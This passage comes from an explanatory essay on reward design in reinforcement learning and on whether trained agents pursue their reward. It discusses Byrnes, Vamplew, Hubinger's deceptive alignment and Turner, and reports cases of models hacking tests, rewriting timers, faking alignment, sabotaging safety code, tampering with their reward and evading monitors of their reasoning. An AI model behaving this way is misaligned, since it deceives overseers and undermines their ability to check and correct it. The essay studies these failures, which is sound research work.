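He does not apply the whole argument to language models, which he thinks inherit much of their decent behaviour from human writing. In *Foom & Doom 2* he expects the old failures to return with the next kind of AI, because engineers write rewards for reinforcement learning in code, not ordinary language. But as a commenter on one of his later posts points out, developers of language models write principles in ordinary language and have another model judge how well an answer follows them. This weakens his contrast between code and language but doesn't remove the problem, because an agent can learn to fool the judging model.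 Skalse and colleagues call learned rewards "almost certainly hackable".

### Copying human social drives

Byrnes thinks a good reward probably exists but that hardly anyone is looking for it. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, also from 2025, he complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change to the reward can transform the agent. A program like AlphaZero would become superhumanly good at losing if it received +1 for losing and −1 for winning.

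One of his examples shows why the obvious rewards fail. A penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, because the designer can punish only the lies that somebody detects. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each lie and a penalty of 5 if the lie is detected. If people detect 30 per cent of its lies, each lie is worth $1 - 0.3 \times 5 = -0.5$ on average, so the agent should be honest. But if it learns to tell only lies with a 10 per cent chance of detection, each is worth $+0.5$ on average, and the penalty has taught it to lie more carefully.

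*Reward Function Design*, a companion post by Byrnes, calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Almost all rewards in the technical literature are behaviorist. Curiosity is an exception, because it depends on what the agent can predict. Byrnes believes that human social drives are another exception, because they respond to what a person is thinking.

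Byrnes explains this with the example of spiders. Just believing that a spider is nearby is unpleasant. If evolution had given people only an inborn dislike of the sight of spiders, anyone who saw one could feel better by closing their eyes, and would learn that an unseen spider is harmless. He thinks the brain's reward system detects that the thought resembles the sight, and so produces a real penalty for the thought.

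He applies the same idea to two social drives, which he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes it unpleasant to believe that a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to imagine that people we admire would approve of what we are doing, and he suspects people turn their attention to this thousands of times a day. These drives give a person some reason to behave well when nobody is watching. A cleaning robot with something similar would lose reward whenever it expected the dirt to upset its owner, even if she wasn't going to inspect.

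Byrnes also sketches an agent that judges its plans partly by how they unfold. It would score each plan separately on how many paperclips the plan will eventually produce and on whether humans stay in control throughout, then choose a plan that does well on both. Such an agent might accept shutdown even though this would mean fewer paperclips. A reward for the final outcome alone cannot ensure that humans stay in control throughout, because the agent could take control now and hand it back at the end.

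This is a research programme, and Byrnes says he has no complete plan. His hypotheses about how social drives work in the brain need many more experiments. People who have these drives still treat others badly quite often, and he claims only that the drives lead to compassion "at least, sometimes". A machine with human-like drives might also direct them at other machines.

Rewarding an agent for its thoughts could also push it to hide its intentions. It might learn to fool the instrument that reads its thoughts, instead of a camera. METR praises OpenAI for not training its model against its written reasoning, because doing so would put the same pressure on the model. Human social drives seem to withstand this pressure to some extent, since most people don't manage to reason themselves out of caring about their friends. Explaining why might be the most useful result of Byrnes's programme.

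### Several objectives and regular review

For safety, Vamplew and colleagues recommend the more modest change of keeping the objectives separate. They compare Silver and colleagues' pebble collector with a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent consumes every available resource to make paperclips. Silver and colleagues present the collector's behaviour as a sign of growing intelligence, but Vamplew and colleagues regard it as inherently dangerous when nothing limits the maximisation. They also think nobody can be expected to write the right reward on the first attempt, since people disagree about ethics and their priorities change.

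In this scheme, an agent first learns a range of policies that suit different trade-offs between its objectives. It then follows the one that best fits the current priorities. An overseer reviews the results regularly and after any accident. If people's priorities have changed, the overseer can switch to another policy without retraining the agent. If the review reveals an objective that nobody had included, such as keeping wedding rings out of the bin, the designers have to change the system itself.

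Vamplew and colleagues describe a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory. The system recognises the parrot as an animal, but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged products and lost production. It should notice that it is uncertain, ask a responsible person, and shut down safely if it cannot reach anyone. If there is no time to ask, it has to act at once and report what it did. In this design, shutting down is a sensible response to uncertainty, but an agent rewarded for survival would treat it as the worst possible outcome.

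Separate scores can also make some kinds of hacking easier to notice. When the cleaning robot learned to clean only before inspections, its total reward for ten days rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which looks like progress. Separate scores would show the owner that the robot still passed every inspection while using a tenth as much electricity as before, and she might wonder how. But this works only if somebody thought to measure electricity and the robot cannot alter the record. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers or behave in ways too complicated for them to follow. They still prefer attempting oversight to having none, and think an agent with several objectives would at least be easier to inspect.

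## Whether a trained agent comes to pursue its reward

People who warn about bribed examiners and faked inspections assume that an agent will pursue whatever reward its designers measure. Training favours behaviour that earns a high reward, but this does not establish that the trained agent wants the reward, meaning that it would choose the reward even when doing so did not help with the task.

Suppose the cleaning robot could earn a reward during training only by cleaning, because it could not hide plates or reach the computer that stores its scores. Robots with three different aims would have behaved identically. They would start to behave differently only when easier options, such as hiding plates, became available.

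| What the robot wants | In training | When it can hide dirty plates | When it can also change its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean house | Cleans | Cleans | Cleans |
| To pass inspections | Cleans | Hides the plates | Hides the plates |
| A high score | Cleans | Hides the plates | Changes the score |

All three robots earn the same reward in training, so the training record cannot tell the designer which of them she has.

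### Selected for one thing, aiming at another

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a process selects a system to do from what the system itself aims at, if it aims at anything. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle but its designer did the searching. On their account, plants follow rules that natural selection has tuned, whereas human brains make their own plans and so have their own objectives.

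If training produces a system of this kind, there are two objectives. Training picks the system's parameters $\theta$ by an outer objective, and the system picks its policy $\pi$ by an inner one:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{outer}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{inner}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

The optimal reward problem has the same two levels, but Singh and colleagues listed the rewards their agents could have. Here nobody specifies the inner objective, and training keeps any inner objective that happens to lead to high scores.

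Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. In these mazes, an agent that seeks doors earns the same reward as one that seeks red things. If the agent then enters a maze with a blue door and a red object in a corner, it may go straight to the red object. In that case, its skill at navigating mazes has carried over to the new maze without the goal of reaching the door.

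In another example, pressing a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and the agent's reward depends on the lamp. Because of the delay, the training data show that the reward comes from the lamp and not from pressing the button. But an agent that likes pressing the button and one that likes the light both press the button as often as they can, so training based only on behavior cannot distinguish them.

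An agent might understand the outer objective and score well on it to protect some other goal until training ends. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

Whether training produces an inner optimiser at all depends partly on the environment. Suppose training can do a total amount of searching $P$, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. The environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, and each needs a different policy. Training can tune the agent's response to each situation, or it can spend $f(x)$ bits on building an agent that does $x$ bits of searching for itself wherever it finds itself. The amount of searching that goes into each situation is then

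$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose $P = 1{,}000$ and $f(x) = 10x^2$. With 20 kinds of situation, an agent that does no searching gets 50 bits for each, and the best mixture, at $x=1$, raises that only to 50.5. With 200 kinds, an agent that does no searching gets 5 bits for each, and one that does 10 bits of its own searching gets 10. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but if it is roughly right, the rich environments that the reward-is-enough hypothesis relies on are the ones most likely to produce agents with objectives of their own.

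Evolution is their example of the whole process. Natural selection favoured inclusive fitness and produced brains that plan. Yet people don't generally care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. In *AGI Ruin*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky adds the example of contraception, one of many technologies that arrived too quickly for natural selection to respond. People still desire sex, which used to lead to children, but contraception lets them satisfy that desire without having children.

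Proxy rewards such as pain and the taste of food save an animal a lot of calculation. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

### Small families in Uppsala

People who have few children may still be doing what natural selection favours. A couple with two children might eventually have more descendants than a couple with five, if the two children grow up richer and have larger families themselves. Several theoretical models predict this. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* observes that behavioural ecologists long assumed that people in industrial societies do not maximise fitness, and that this assumption may partly explain why they studied these societies so little.

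In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested the idea on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. They used Swedish registers to follow these people and their descendants until 2009. The cohort's parents had 3.2 children on average, and the cohort members had 1.7.

Cohort members from small families got better school marks, went to university more often and had higher incomes. Those from families of one or two children had marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more. The benefit was larger when the parents were already well off, and some of it reached the parents' great-grandchildren.

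Having fewer children did not lead to more descendants. The number of grandchildren and great-grandchildren rose almost linearly with the number of children a cohort member had, even among the largest families. Goodman and colleagues also estimated each person's long-term fitness by adding up the further children that every living descendant could expect, weighted by relatedness. Someone with four living grandchildren, each expecting 1.5 more children, would score $4 \times 0.25 \times 1.5 = 1.5$. The number of children a person had explained 71 per cent of the variation in this score, and the number that would have maximised the score was far above 1.7.

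This is good evidence that small families reduced fitness in Sweden, and that their descendants did not make up the loss within a few generations. It is less clear why people had small families. One explanation listed in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* is that contraception separated sex from reproduction, and natural selection had never given people a desire for a particular family size. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan argues instead that people evolved to seek wealth and status, which used to lead to surviving children, and that they now limit their families to pursue both. The Swedish results fit Kaplan's account well, but the registers don't record what people wanted. The study also covers only one cohort, in a country with an unusually strong welfare state.

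### What the comparison with evolution can support

Hubinger and colleagues call evolution an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such a gap can exist, but they do not expect the comparison to survive close scrutiny. They note that evolution could specify a brain only indirectly, through DNA, whereas deep learning adjusts each connection in the network directly. An AI system may also be able to observe its outer objective much more easily than a hunter-gatherer could observe fitness. Both differences suggest that the gap could be smaller in machines.

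*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) gives another argument against comparing AI training to evolution. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when AI abilities suddenly increase, as human abilities did once culture took off. Pope argues that in most animals, each generation performs many billions of steps of learning, all of which is lost when the animals die. Natural selection passes on only a slight change in how common each trait is. Human abilities could therefore increase suddenly when people began to pass on what they had learned. A neural network already keeps what it learns in its parameters, so its training has no similar loss for a later breakthrough to prevent.

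"All" is too strong, since many animals learn from their parents, and beavers inherit dams. But the general point is a strong objection to using evolution to forecast a sudden jump in ability. It is a weaker objection to the claim that selection can produce agents with other goals, since one example is enough to show that. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence* similarly argues that explaining one development in human history is no reason to stop citing evolution as evidence altogether.

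Pope's argument also suggests that training is more closely comparable to learning within one lifetime, with the brain's own reward in place of fitness. The result of this comparison is milder, because people mostly do come to want the kinds of things that have rewarded them, such as food and company. Few want the reward signal itself so much that they would give up their friends for a drug that supplied it.

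Another reply is that evolution produced more or less what it selected for. Natural selection acted on appetites, fears and attachments, which people still have, rather than on a wish for descendants, which didn't exist. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* concludes that, so far as the analogy holds, AI systems should be much more likely to do what training selected them to do. A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* makes a similar argument from engineering, that developers train networks for very specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for.

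These replies count against the pessimistic version of the analogy, in which a trained system's goals bear no resemblance to its training. They are less reassuring about unfamiliar situations. People buy artificial sweeteners because they still enjoy sweetness, as natural selection shaped them to. A robot that kept the aim of passing inspections would similarly do what training had selected until it found the cupboard.

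*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes that the human case is a failure. Before farming there were probably a few million people, and now there are more than eight billion. We have also found no remains of other intelligent species that stopped reproducing and died out. If intelligent brains regularly abandoned what natural selection had shaped them to do, we might expect to find some, such as ruined cities built by the ancestors of elephants.

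This refutes any version of the argument in which intelligence has already been a disaster for human genes. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the Uppsala cohort did not replace itself, and in 2012 Goodman and colleagues noted that more than half the world's population had birth rates below replacement. A large population is also different from high fitness, and a gene that made people want more children could still spread. The fact that elephants have not built cities is poor evidence if intelligence like ours has evolved only once.

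### What a reward does to a network

Alexander Turner, whose theorem on power-seeking bears on shutdown, doubts that a reward should count as a goal in the first place. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, considers mainly policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's policy directly. In their simplest form, after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and obtains a return $R$, its parameters change by

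$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the direction of change that makes the action more likely in that state, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Suppose a robot is equally likely to pick up a piece of rubbish or walk past it, and has one adjustable number for each choice. If it picks up the rubbish and $R = 1$, then with $\alpha = 1$ the probability of picking it up next time rises from 0.5 to 0.73. If $R = 0$, nothing changes. The return enters the formula only as a multiplier, so the robot need not observe, predict or represent it.

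Turner therefore describes reward as strengthening whatever computations led to it. Someone who goes out for pizza may be thinking that the shop is nearby and that it will be fun to see friends there. When the taste of the pizza produces a reward, these thoughts become more likely to guide later decisions. Thoughts about reward would become stronger too, but only if the person was already having them.

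Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, and the robot eventually learns what the button does. The robot could press the button itself, but its training has strengthened decisions about rubbish, not button-pressing. If it cares about rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would gradually turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor.

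Training selects agents for high reward, but Turner argues that this does not show they will want high reward, because natural selection favoured inclusive fitness and did not produce animals that want it. If an agent is rewarded exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things.

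Some reinforcement-learning methods provably find the policy with the highest return, but the proofs require the agent to explore far more thoroughly than any real agent could. Turner points out that such a method would force a person to travel across the world for cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough. But if a real person never tries cocaine, the reward never strengthens the habit. An agent that tried every action once would soon try one that killed it.

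Turner, like Hubinger and colleagues, uses evolution to argue that selecting for something need not produce an agent that wants it. Hubinger and colleagues treat a difference between the inner and outer objectives as a problem to solve. Turner, however, sees the reward only as a tool for shaping the agent, so a robot that cares about rubbish instead of reward may be exactly what its designer wanted. His argument refutes the version of the evolution analogy in which any departure from the reward is a malfunction, but it does not show that the goals an agent acquires will be good.

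He accepts that some people value reward for its own sake, and expects that intelligent agents will often value it as a secondary goal. In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he withdraws an argument that assumed an agent would acquire other goals long before it had any idea of reward. A language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen.

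### Agents that kept the wrong lesson

Experiments have produced behaviour much like that in the red doors example. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the training levels. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent often avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is now usually called "goal misgeneralisation", though the agent may not have had a goal in any strong sense, because a habit of running right would produce the same behaviour.

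Selection can produce useful behaviour in systems too small to want anything. Shkolnikov evolved controllers, each with only 20 adjustable numbers, that used a sensor to steer towards food. Halfway through one run, he swapped left and right in the sensor. A population that could no longer adapt kept applying the old rule and steered away from the food, while a population still under selection acquired a new rule. The objective stayed the same throughout, but it existed only in the selection process, not in any controller.

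Rewarding a language model can change much more than the behavior that is rewarded. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported the best-known case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, such as making a program exit early with a signal that the tests had passed. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where these tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, reasoned about pretending to share its developers' goals, and sometimes tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as a coding agent.

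When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable in these tasks, the model still cheated, but most of its other misbehaviour disappeared. The researchers' explanation is that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with bad character, so rewarding it for cheating also strengthened other bad behaviour, but only when the cheating was forbidden.

Models given the same reward for the same tricks developed quite different dispositions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent's reward determines its goals. However, the researchers had supplied the tricks, and the models had learned from human text to associate them with bad character. An agent that had learned everything from its own experience might have no notion of bad character for the reward to strengthen.

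Later work suggests that the effect of rewarding a trick also varies between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. When they instead trained models on examples of cheating, GPT-OSS models generalized the cheating to other problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

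### Cheating without wanting the reward

A model that cheats on a test might want a high reward, or it might have learned to aim at passing tests. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two uses of the term. In one, training reinforces unwanted behaviour because the reward function scores it highly. In the other, a model cheats on an assigned task. The two often occur together, but a model can also cheat when it is not being trained. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, measured the model without training it. The cheating there looks more like a learned tendency than an attempt to obtain reward, though a model that wanted reward and mistook the test for training would behave the same way.

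Turner says that the cheating observed so far is almost entirely unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers into a program. In his sense, an agent seeks reward only if it would rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward. He cites an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which gradually led a model towards altering its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials.

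That is evidence against a strong general desire for reward, but it tests only the crudest way of getting it. An agent could also choose ordinary actions because it expects them to earn reward, and Turner accepts that nobody knows how to test for this reliably. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely, repeating a phrase from its training data, or pursuing reward as a means to something else.

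A reader replying to Turner's essay suggests an intermediate possibility. Models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to aim to "solve the task", but in a sense that is closer to the reward than to what the user meant and that allows tampering with the test code. Another reader mentions a model that was told to minimise a program's running time and rewrote the timer to return zero. These models resemble the robot that aims to pass inspections, which would not tamper with its score but would still leave dirty plates in the cupboard.

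### Able agents with other goals

None of this counts against the claim that a single reward can produce general intelligence. Silver and colleagues define intelligence by what an agent can do. An agent could learn to plan, remember and talk because these abilities earned reward, yet aim at something other than reward, as humans do if fitness counts as the reward.

Whether an agent comes to pursue its reward affects what a designer gets by choosing survival as the reward. An agent that receives 1 for each step it stays alive might come to value a full battery and a quiet corner, because these went along with staying alive in training. It would then have no direct desire for more steps, and the calculation that made resisting shutdown worthwhile would not apply as it stands. Omohundro's argument would still apply, because a robot that is switched off cannot keep its battery full.

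Whether an agent pursues reward also depends on its design. Turner's argument applies best to agents whose rewards only adjust their policy. A program like AlphaZero is designed to pursue predicted reward, because it chooses moves by searching ahead for those it predicts will lead to a win. Hubinger and colleagues think that building in the search could remove some causes of a mismatch between an agent's goal and its reward. But the agent learns its predictions, and training does not determine what it will predict in unfamiliar situations. If such an agent is trained to reach doors and sees only red ones, it may predict a reward for anything red and search efficiently for red things.

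The agents that Silver and Sutton propose would keep learning throughout their lives. One that ran past the coin would receive less reward than it predicted and could correct itself, as the controllers still under selection did when their sensor changed. Continued learning should therefore bring an agent's aims closer to its reward in situations it meets repeatedly, but it cannot correct a mistake that the agent can make only once.
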